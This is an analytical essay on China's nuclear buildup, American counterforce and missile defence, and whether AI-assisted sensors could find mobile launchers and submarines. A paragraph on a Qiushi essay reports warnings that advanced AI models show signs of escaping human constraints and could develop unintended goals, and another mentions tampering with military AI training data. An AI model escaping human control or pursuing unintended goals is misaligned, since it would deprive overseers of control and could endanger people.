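Li and Wu's most important point is that the two countries are building different kinds of systems. China put missiles on trucks so that some would survive an attack. Since 1998, the United States has tried to develop satellite radars that could track those trucks through cloud and darkness by detecting the frequency shift in echoes from moving targets. Such radars could stop China from retaliating if they found the trucks, but hiding the trucks does not stop the United States from retaliating. Traditional theories of arms races miss this difference because they compare how fast two rivals add similar weapons.

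The same reasoning applies at sea, where China wants quieter submarines and the United States wants to track them. Even rough tracking would help the United States send ships with interceptors to the right area. China also fears precise conventional missiles, because an American president might be more willing to fire them at Chinese launchers than to order a nuclear strike. Zhao reports that this worry grew after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles in 2019 and showed interest in stationing such missiles near China.

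Li and Wu deliberately consider only what the American programmes could do, not what they are for. That is sensible for a Chinese planner, who cannot rely on American intentions, but it makes the contrast look sharper than it is. A radar that follows missile trucks would also follow tanks and conventional missile launchers, which the United States would want to find in a war over Taiwan. A missile that can survive to retaliate can also be fired first, or protect a conventional attack by making Americans afraid to intervene. Li Bin acknowledges this last concern in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, and concedes that experts in both countries notice the other side's changes more readily than their own.

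### Survival or status

If Li and Wu are right, the simplest explanation of the buildup is that China needed more weapons, and better ways to protect them, to be sure it could retaliate. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that American technology has influenced Chinese planning for decades but doubts that it is the main cause of the buildup.

The timing of China's nuclear build-up is one reason to doubt that American technology explains it. China did not greatly expand its forces after President Reagan launched a missile shield programme in 1983, or after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. American capabilities have improved gradually since then, yet China began building three large silo fields at once. A defender of the technical explanation could answer that China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002, and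 that gradual improvements add up.

Zhao also thinks silos are a poor answer to missile defence. China could have spent the money on better decoys, more manoeuvrable missiles or launches from directions that American radars cover badly. Russia had the same worry and developed new kinds of delivery systems instead. But Zhao concedes that silos may be particularly useful against a disarming strike. This is a large concession, because attacking all of them would require much of the American missile force. For the same reason, Li and Wu seem to go too far in saying that numbers hardly matter.

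Zhao also argues against the technical explanation by pointing to how people in China behaved. Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silos in 2021, senior Chinese experts, including some in the military, were arguing that the country's deterrent was still largely credible. Many experts privately say they still do not understand the military reason for the buildup. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion, saying that China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao argues that if American weapons were the main cause, Beijing had every reason to say so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts' surprise mostly shows that nobody consulted them, and Beijing could have issued the denials whatever the reason for the buildup. Zhao thinks it did so partly to deflect international pressure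 and buy time.

Xi Jinping's early instructions to the missile force came before the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 and long before Golden Dome, so neither can have started China's nuclear buildup. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used about it. He made it a full military service in 2015 and told it to speed up in 2016. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he ordered the military to "accelerate" its work on strategic deterrence.

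Zhao thinks Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise whatever China did, and believed a formidable arsenal would persuade Americans that the balance of power had shifted and that they should accept China as it was. Chinese officials call this role "strategic counterbalance". Earlier leaders valued nuclear weapons for status too. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without them China could not have been called a major power. Fear also played a part, especially after 2020, when the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China should prepare for possible armed confrontation with the United States.

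This explanation fits the way Chinese leaders use the term "strategic stability". Li Bin and some other technical and military scholars define it much as Americans do. Another Chinese school of thought applies it to the whole relationship between countries, with nuclear weapons as just one factor. According to Zhao, China's leaders take this broader view and think stability depends above all on Washington accepting the legitimacy of China's political system and respecting its core interests. An American promise to stop tracking missile trucks would not meet either condition.

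The two explanations imply different behaviour. If China mainly wants its weapons to survive, it would probably slow down once it was confident that enough would. It would also spend heavily on hiding them, perhaps leave some silos empty as decoys, and respond if the United States limited its own sensors and defences. If China is mainly after status and leverage, it would probably keep building towards American numbers, and American restraint on technology would make little difference. SIPRI's estimate that China added only 20 warheads in 2025 fits the first explanation, but production problems could also account for it.

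China's attitude to talks offers another test. Rust describes a 2025 argument by Wu that China may be becoming confident enough in its arsenal to discuss reducing nuclear risks. If Beijing became more open to such talks as its silos filled, that would support the technical explanation. Internal planning papers would be much better evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see them soon. Based on the public evidence, Zhao makes a good case that politics set the pace of the buildup, but a weaker case that survival was a minor motive.

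### What Chinese writers hope and fear from AI

China's military wants to become "intelligentised", which means building AI into everything from logistics to command. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a survey of Chinese-language writing on the subject, Yuan (2026) found analysts who hope AI will process battlefield data faster, speed up decisions and improve war games. Some see it as a chance to overtake the American military.

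Many of the same analysts fear that American AI-enabled surveillance could find China's launchers on land and at sea, allowing precise conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy them. AI could also improve the warning on which American missile defences depend. Qi Haotian of Peking University describes removing a rival's ability to retaliate as "a possibility and a temptation". Qi writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026) that the weaker side could then have to choose between using its weapons and losing them.

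Misjudgment is the other common fear. AI might leave leaders less time to think, or make errors that nobody can explain. An enemy could also tamper with its training data so that it misidentifies what it detects. Yuan found that Chinese analysts have little trust in AI for nuclear command and insist that humans stay central. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see a no-first-use policy as part of the remedy, because a country that will not fire first can have a simpler command system and take more time to decide.

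Yuan also found that Chinese experts, less worried than Li and Wu, were generally confident that deterrence would hold, because nuclear powers can harden, hide and duplicate their forces and because current uses of AI in nuclear systems are limited. It is hard to establish from public sources how far China has put AI into its own nuclear forces, so Chinese experts' writing is an uncertain guide to what the country's military is doing.

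China wants AI for more than defence. Yuan cites an American study which found that Beijing has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming eventually to track American submarines around the world. If this worked, it would threaten America's ability to retaliate, just as Li and Wu say American sensors threaten China's. Qi writes with unusual frankness that both countries want to use the technology to change the balance in their favour and that neither is willing to appear weak.

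In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, such systems might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. It also warned that military command systems are shortening the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated these passages in a shorter extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), evidently because the editors wanted people to read them.

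The essay's publication in *Qiushi* suggests that the party is comfortable with officials discussing loss of control as a serious danger, but it does not commit the government to anything. The essay's practical proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive blocs for the lack of trust that holds back cooperation on military AI, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay does not mention nuclear weapons.

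### American doubts and Chinese replies

American critics object first to China's secrecy, which leaves other governments guessing where its nuclear buildup will end. *Want an explanation for China’s nuclear build-up*, in Australia's The Strategist, makes the same complaint. Li Bin replies that secrecy once protected the weapons. In the 1980s China had so few long-range missiles that an attacker might have hoped to destroy them all, but because China hid the total, the attacker could not be sure of having found every one. Li calls this "quantitative ambiguity" and says it stopped being enough as American detection improved. The Chinese government answers that openness about intentions matters most.

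Li's argument still justifies hiding the location of each launcher. It is a weaker reason to hide the total number of warheads now that China has about 620, because an attacker who knew the total would still have to find them. China would probably lose little by publishing a rough figure, and American planners would have less reason to assume the worst.

Americans see the silo fields as far larger than a minimum deterrent requires. Li replies that China's growth helps ensure that both countries can retaliate, and that it alarms some Americans because they are used to superiority. He also thinks Washington contradicts itself by asking for talks on strategic stability while building defences that would weaken China's ability to retaliate. But "minimum" has no fixed meaning in Chinese policy. The government could use the word to describe 200 warheads or 1,000, so outsiders cannot use it to predict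 when construction will stop.

The hardest doubt to answer is whether China would keep its no-first-use pledge. A government can break such a promise in a desperate war, and the Pentagon thinks China might do so over Taiwan. The pledge also seems to cover a case in which American conventional missiles were destroying China's nuclear launchers. Taken literally, "under any circumstances" means that China would not respond with nuclear weapons even then, but any leader would find that hard to do.

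Chinese officials reply that their policy has been the most consistent of any nuclear power's, and that China has never threatened another country with nuclear weapons. In 1994 China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty under which all five would renounce first use, and it made a similar proposal in 2024. American officials have a strategic reason to refuse, because a mutual pledge would rule out the nuclear threats that Washington uses to deter conventional attacks on its allies.

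Until now, the best evidence for China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has been that it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, which makes a surprise attack difficult. If China moves many of those warheads onto missiles by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, outsiders would have much less reason to believe the pledge, even if China did not change it.

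## Whether AI can find mobile launchers and submarines

American hopes of limiting damage and Chinese fears of a disarming strike both depend on whether the United States could find weapons that China is trying to hide. Silos are easy to find, so the debate is about mobile launchers and submarines. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both, leaving no country sure that it could retaliate. Most detailed public studies are more sceptical, but the best evidence about what the sensors can do is secret.

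### How satellites find a truck and lose it again

A mobile launcher for an intercontinental missile is a very large truck, and satellites can look for it with cameras, radar or radio receivers. Cameras need daylight and clear skies, while radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar produces an image of the ground and whatever is parked on it, but moving vehicles blur or appear in the wrong place. Moving-target radar, the kind that worries Li and Wu, loses vehicles when they stop. Radio receivers can detect the crew's radio transmissions, but the crew can switch the radio off.

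The United States probably already collects more surveillance data than its analysts can examine, and AI could sort it much faster. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training recognition software. Software can also combine weak evidence from different sensors. For example, it could link a radar echo the length of a launcher to a support vehicle that a camera caught on the same road an hour earlier.

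The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* expects progress to come from combining many sources of information, not from any single sensor. During the Cold War, a satellite passed over only occasionally. In the future the paper describes, drones, satellites, hacked computers, phone tracking and human informants would all detect a launcher frequently, and AI would direct the search and combine the results.

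Combining data from different sensors matters because it can reduce false alarms. Suppose one satellite pass captures a million large vehicles, including all 130 or so of China's mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If the software recognises every launcher but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other vehicles, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, or nearly eight for each real launcher. A second sensor could remove most of them if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

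Even a correct sighting soon goes out of date. If a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the sighting. The area grows with the square of the delay, so a delay six times as long makes the search area 36 times as large. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres.

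| Minutes since sighting | Radius (km) | Area (square km) | Fewest warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 79 | 2 |
| 11 | 11 | 380 | 8 |
| 30 | 30 | 2,830 | 57 |
| 60 | 60 | 11,310 | 225 |

The true numbers would be higher, because the blast circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Even without counting the overlap, attacking 130 launchers with 57 warheads each would take over 7,400 warheads, about four times as many as the United States has deployed. With two warheads per launcher, it would take 260.

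AI can shorten only part of the delay between the last sighting of a launcher and the explosion. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to spot a launcher in an image, and a missile from the United States needs another 30 to arrive. Software that did the analysts' work in one minute would shrink the area where the launcher could be from 11,310 square kilometres to about 3,000. Covering that area would still take about 60 warheads per launcher. With the same software, a missile that took ten minutes to arrive from a submarine near the Chinese coast would reduce the area to 380 square kilometres. To do much better, the attacker would need weapons already close to the launchers, or weapons that could receive new target positions in flight.

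The satellites would also have to photograph each place often enough to keep track of a moving launcher. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that photograph a given place about six times a day, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. That would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes, in which a truck at 60 km/h could reach any point in an area of over 7,200 square kilometres. Crews can also work out when satellites will pass overhead and move between passes. Drones could watch continuously, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests, but they would have to survive deep inside China's air defences.

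Roads and terrain change these figures considerably. A heavy missile truck cannot drive at 60 km/h across country. If it was last seen on a mountain road with no turnings, half an hour later it must be on a 60-kilometre stretch of that road, which eight warheads could cover instead of 57. Software with a good map could also rule out roads that are too narrow and bridges that are too weak. In a dense road network, the launcher has many more places to go, so the full circle is a better estimate of where it could be. Mountains also protect launchers by blocking radar and shielding them from blast. Once a launcher enters a tunnel, the attacker has to watch every exit and may not know where they all are.

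### What the models assume

In the last big wartime hunt for mobile launchers, American and allied aircraft searched for Iraq's missile trucks for weeks in 1991. The US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but scholars disagree about whether they have improved enough for such a hunt to succeed.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology may have made nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy. Countries have protected these weapons by hardening them against blast and by concealing them, but they argue that more accurate warheads have weakened the first protection and better remote sensing the second. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Their example of a hunt for mobile launchers is set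 in North Korea, which has about one-eightieth of China's area. Aircraft can also watch North Korea from outside its borders. An attacker that could watch North Korea's roads might still be far from able to watch China's.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin examined whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow the movements of China's DF-31, a truck-mounted missile. He thought the missiles might not survive an attack, given the size of the American arsenal, but doubted that the satellites could track them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures.

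The most detailed of these models is in *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to see how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow, and placed warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher could be. Using real arsenals as a guide, he calculated that an attack would require at least 50 satellites, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

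That price may fall as satellites and launches get cheaper, but MacDonald's scepticism rests mainly on countermeasures, many of which are cheap or already available. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles enough to upset strategic stability. This is good evidence about radar satellites, but weaker evidence about a search that also used drones, intercepted signals and informants.

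*Living with Uncertainty* (2020) is by Wu, who also wrote the study of American damage limitation with Li. It uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate the ability of China's whole force to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was "far from assured" in all three years. In a seminar on the same model, *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu attributed this to a Chinese nuclear philosophy that relies partly on the taboo against nuclear use and puts political control of the weapons ahead of their survival.

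If Wu is right, China went decades without a secure second strike, and nobody attacked it. One explanation is that a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Another is that neither Moscow nor Washington wanted to attack in those years, in which case this history is weak evidence about a war over Taiwan.

The model also covers only the period before the buildup. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two exercises that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran in 2022. In these exercises, a larger and more varied arsenal made China's ability to retaliate more secure. The results depend on what the designers assumed about each weapon, but their direction is hard to dispute, because an attacker must now deal with hundreds of new silos as well as the mobile launchers.

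### Listening for submarines

Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Its range varies widely. A Chinese study examined the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide and is the main route from the East China Sea to the open Pacific. It estimated that an American array towed behind a ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, while a large array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90.

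Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites these figures in one of the most thorough public assessments of whether missile submarines can stay hidden. He also describes the alternatives to listening:

- **Active sonar** sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can find a very quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away and avoid it.
- **Magnetic sensors** detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, at a range of about a kilometre. The effect weakens with the cube of the distance. Some people claim a range of 6 kilometres for new quantum sensors, which implies about 216 times the sensitivity, and decoys could easily fool such a sensor if they roughly imitated a submarine's magnetic field.
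- **Radar satellites** can sometimes detect the disturbance that a submarine's wake makes at the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s, but the chance of success falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep.
- **Lasers** fired from satellites can reach the upper layers of the sea, but not through cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

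AI could help to detect faint submarines against background noise. Detection software has to decide many thousands of times an hour whether a signal comes from a target or the sea. Setting its threshold too high makes it miss submarines, but lowering it too far produces more false alarms than users can handle, and strings of these can look just like a real submarine's track. A better algorithm improves this trade-off but cannot remove it. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

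Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar view in the newest academic study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He expects this improvement to be gradual and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick's worked example shows how large the search would be. Five Chinese submarines are patrolling 3 million square kilometres of sea, and the United States sends ten attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines. The example assumes the United States already knows which fifth of the area each Chinese submarine is in, so two hunters can search each sector of 600,000 square kilometres. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h, detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, and never has a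 false alarm. It therefore searches 200 square kilometres an hour, and a pair needs about 1,500 hours, or 63 days, to cover its sector once.

That would be enough if the submarines stayed still, but a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. A random search has a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/63) of finding a given submarine within *t* days, which reaches 95% only after roughly 180 days. The chance of having found all five by then is about 77%, and the hunters would still have to follow each one until the attack.

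The example also leaves out China's defences. The longer a hunter searches, the more likely it is to pass a Chinese sensor. If it encounters sensors at three times the rate it encounters its target, it has a 75% chance of being found before it finds the target.

Underwater drones might replace the attack submarines, but they soon run out of power. In a Chinese study, a large drone with an improved power source had a range of about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, or about 12 days. A missile submarine stays at sea for months, so drones would have to follow it in relays. Stefanick assumes that one drone could signal another 10 kilometres away, which is generous, since a signal that loud would probably alert the submarine. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

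### Soviet, Chinese and American waters

The US Navy has tracked a rival's missile submarines before. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, so American attack submarines could wait for them and follow. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former Pacific Fleet commander, recalled in an interview that Stefanick quotes, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

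Green and Long, who defend damage limitation, argued in 2015 that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far better than most scholars believed. This is a good reason to be cautious about today's reassuring studies, because outside experts may again be underestimating a secret capability.

The conditions that gave the United States its advantage over the Soviet navy have since changed. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and about 50 in 2022. Submarines have become quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage.

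It is uncertain how noisy China's submarines are. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that they were easier to detect than Russia's Akula class, while some Chinese sources say they are about as noisy as the older American Los Angeles class. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

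China compensates by keeping these submarines close to home, where its aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten the forces searching for them. Listening is also difficult there. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. But China has only six of these submarines, and some will be in port. If they moved to the Bohai Sea to bring part of the continental United States within range, an attacker would have much less water to search, though sending its own submarines into such a small, shallow sea would be dangerous.

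American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Under Stefanick's generous assumptions, ten Chinese attack submarines would need about 625 days to sweep 30 million square kilometres once. A Chinese breakthrough against American submarines therefore looks much less likely than an American one against China's.

China is still investing heavily. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, describes China's undersea expansion as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned network in five layers, from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok and shared data in real time. An exercise in familiar waters is weak evidence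 that China could find an American missile submarine in mid-ocean. The network is a more immediate threat to American attack submarines near China, so it may do more to protect China's deterrent than to endanger America's.

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian study that looks ahead to the 2050s, is much more pessimistic about whether submarines can stay hidden. It warns that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Stefanick's forecast covers the next 20 years and beyond, so part of the disagreement is about timing. The disagreement still matters to governments now, because submarines that enter service in the 2030s will be at sea in the 2050s.

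### Destroying every weapon at once

Finding most of an arsenal is much easier than finding all of it. If an attacker has 100 targets and an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 99% per target, it is about 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.9% per target.

At 95%, five targets survive on average. That might satisfy a supporter of damage limitation, but not someone who wants to attack without suffering retaliation, particularly if one of the five is a submarine.

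Real failures would be correlated. A type of Chinese decoy that the Americans had never noticed could fool them at every site. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon if there is no such decoy, but there is a 10% chance that one exists and would save half the weapons. The chance of destroying all 100 weapons falls only from 37% to 33%, but there is now a 10% chance that about 50 survive, which was practically impossible when failures were independent.

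Linked outcomes can also help the attacker. If every launcher relied on the same flawed method of hiding, one discovery could expose them all, and the chance of complete success would be far higher than multiplying the individual odds suggests. But the attacker would have difficulty knowing whether the links helped or hurt it. It cannot rehearse against the real arsenal, and years of successful tracking in peacetime would not reveal a trick that China was saving for war. Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

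### Nets, decoys and false data

Many ways to defeat a search are cheap. Crews can hide launchers under netting or bridges and build dummy trucks. If China had five convincing decoys for each of its 130 launchers, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would face 780 targets. Jammers can overwhelm a radar satellite with noise or feed it false echoes, though false echoes require very accurate knowledge of the satellite's position. China could also attack the satellites, but Lawfare notes that constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites are harder to disable than a few large ones.

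Similar tricks work at sea. Russia has developed an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres. A navy could also play back a recording of a real submarine. Shallow water helps this deception because, at long range, it strips out the high frequencies that would distinguish the recording from the real submarine.

AI can improve deception as well as detection. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist argues that AI is more likely to increase uncertainty in war than to reduce it, because the hider can use it to work out what will mislead the seeker. Fetter and Sankaran also expect new technologies to offer new ways to deceive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute report is much more optimistic about tracking, but it predicts that countries will use AI to generate false images,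 voices and intercepted messages that misrepresent the location and readiness of their missiles.

Combining data from different sensors makes deception harder, however. A plywood truck may fool a camera, but it has no engine heat, makes no radio calls and leaves no deep tyre tracks. A decoy that has to fool several sensors will cost more, and it must also behave plausibly for weeks. But China only needs enough decoys to work that an American president would doubt the list of targets.

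The United States may soon learn more about how hard mobile launchers are to find by trying to hide its own. Its Army and Marine Corps have new units with truck-mounted conventional missiles for use in the Pacific, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats their survival against Chinese surveillance as an open question.

On the public evidence, AI will probably make Chinese launchers, and perhaps submarines, easier to find, but it probably will not give an attacker good reason to believe that every one has been found. A much faster advance in AI could change this if it made sensors cheap enough to deploy in vast numbers before China could respond. But Chinese commanders cannot test their decoys against secret American software, so they may prepare for the possibility that the decoys will fail.

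## Whether a large AI lead could block retaliation by other means

A country that could not find every enemy weapon might still escape retaliation if it could shoot down the missiles that survived its attack, or delay the order to fire them. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks a large enough lead in AI could make this feasible by the mid-2030s.

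### Too expensive rather than impossible

According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a disarming strike requires the attacker to destroy the rival's silos, find its submarines and mobile launchers, hit them before the rival can launch on warning, and intercept any missiles that are launched. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to strike even though fallout might kill millions. Pimpale argues that physics does not rule out such a strike, and that the obstacle has been the cost of carrying it out at the necessary scale.

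AI could lower that cost, perhaps tenfold, because much of the work of building satellites and missiles is desk work. In the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, Pimpale found that research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales take 21% or 22%, and making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31% to 51%. He also gives the example of a star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because a small number of buyers pay for all the design and testing.

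The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once, including radar satellites, tens of thousands of interceptors and more accurate missiles. Greater accuracy would allow smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could cut an attack's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack. The rival could respond by building more silos and submarines, but its costs would not have fallen as the leader's had.

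The company accounts suggest that AI would cut costs by less than a factor of ten. If it made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of manufacturing and launch. This is possible, since part of that cost is engineers' pay and suppliers' prices include engineering too. But both companies build in small numbers, whereas a factory making 100,000 interceptors would spread the design cost so thinly that free design would save little on each one. Mass production would lower the price with or without AI, and China is very good at it.

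### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise an extra enemy weapon, divided by what the enemy spent to add it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so the side building missiles can always add them for less than the defence spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 0.1 and the defence could win by building more interceptors.

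Real interceptors cost far more. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale cites 2011 testimony that each of America's long-range interceptors cost about $70 million. He thinks AI and leaner manufacturing could cut that to $3 million. But each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doubts that AI would make digging and concrete much cheaper. If silo costs stayed the same, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. Putting several interceptors in each silo, as he proposes, would reduce the cost per interceptor further.

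The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each target needs. Current American interceptors have about a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If their failures are independent, four fired at the same warhead have a chance of 1 − 0.45^4, or about 96%, of stopping it. At $100,000 each, the four cost $400,000, which is still much less than the $1 million cost of a missile with one warhead. But if the missile also releases five decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead, the defence must fire 24 interceptors. These cost $2.4 million, which brings the ratio back above two. Ignoring the price of the decoys, the defence spends more than the attacker once each missile releases three such objects, including the warhead.

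### From launch to interception

A missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, called the boost phase. During this phase the missile is a single bright target that has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but an interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach it in time.

The warheads then coast through space for around 20 minutes. Radars track them, computers predict their path, and a rocket carries up a small "kill vehicle" that steers itself into a warhead. One base can protect a very large area this way. But space has no air to slow anything down, so a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The atmosphere separates them at the end of the flight, but by then the defence has less than 30 seconds, and each battery of interceptors covers only the area around it.

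The retaliating side chooses when and where to launch its missiles and how many to launch together. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, its current 44 long-range interceptors could engage only 11 warheads, too few to cover the 12 missiles on a single Chinese submarine.

AI could help with tracking and with telling warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such software would need reliable data about the decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also behave misleadingly in missile tests that they expected Americans to watch. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Pimpale thinks that it could reach only coastal targets and that sonar near ports would detect it.

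### What Golden Dome could stop

In January 2025, President Trump ordered what became Golden Dome, a defence against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. The Pentagon kept its design secret, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a hypothetical system that would roughly meet the order's requirements. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the total at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit, which would attack missiles in the boost phase, account for about 60% of that total.

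According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, CBO estimated that keeping 20 interceptors within reach of a launch area would take 7,800 in low orbit, because each spends most of its time over other parts of the world. Twenty would be enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Atmospheric drag brings each interceptor down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would barely reduce the total, because launch makes up less than 5% of the cost.

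Pimpale thinks that with AI the United States could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. That is $200,000 each, less than a hundredth of CBO's figure. He starts from a 1988 official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar scheme, of roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993 without deploying it, so nobody learned whether the estimate was realistic.

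CBO's design needs 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile it can engage at once. If the need grows in proportion to the number of missiles fired together from one area, the first set of interceptors would cost this much:

| Missiles fired together | Interceptors in orbit | At $22 million each | At $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one Chinese submarine) | 9,360 | $206 billion | $1.9 billion |
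| 50 | 39,000 | $858 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 320 (all the new solid-fuel silos) | about 250,000 | $5.5 trillion | $50 billion |

These numbers may be too low. CBO was considering countries such as North Korea. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile, which would double the numbers in every row.

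Even so, Pimpale's argument does not depend on his lowest price. If AI made CBO's interceptors ten times cheaper, a defence against 50 missiles would cost about $86 billion to deploy and $17 billion a year to replenish, which the United States could afford. It would be useless against China's whole force but might stop most of the missiles left after a successful first strike, which is the case that worries Li and Wu.

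China could respond by adding missiles, so the cost-exchange ratio matters again. Each extra surviving missile that China could fire in the same salvo would require another 780 interceptors, which would cost the United States $1.7 billion at a tenth of CBO's price, or $156 million at Pimpale's. If a missile and its silo cost China $50 million, and an American strike destroyed nine out of ten, China would have to spend $500 million to gain one surviving missile. That is less than the United States would spend at the first price, but more than it would spend at the second. The tenfold saving would therefore make the defence affordable for a while, but the United States would need a saving much closer to Pimpale's hundredfold to stay ahead if China kept adding missiles.

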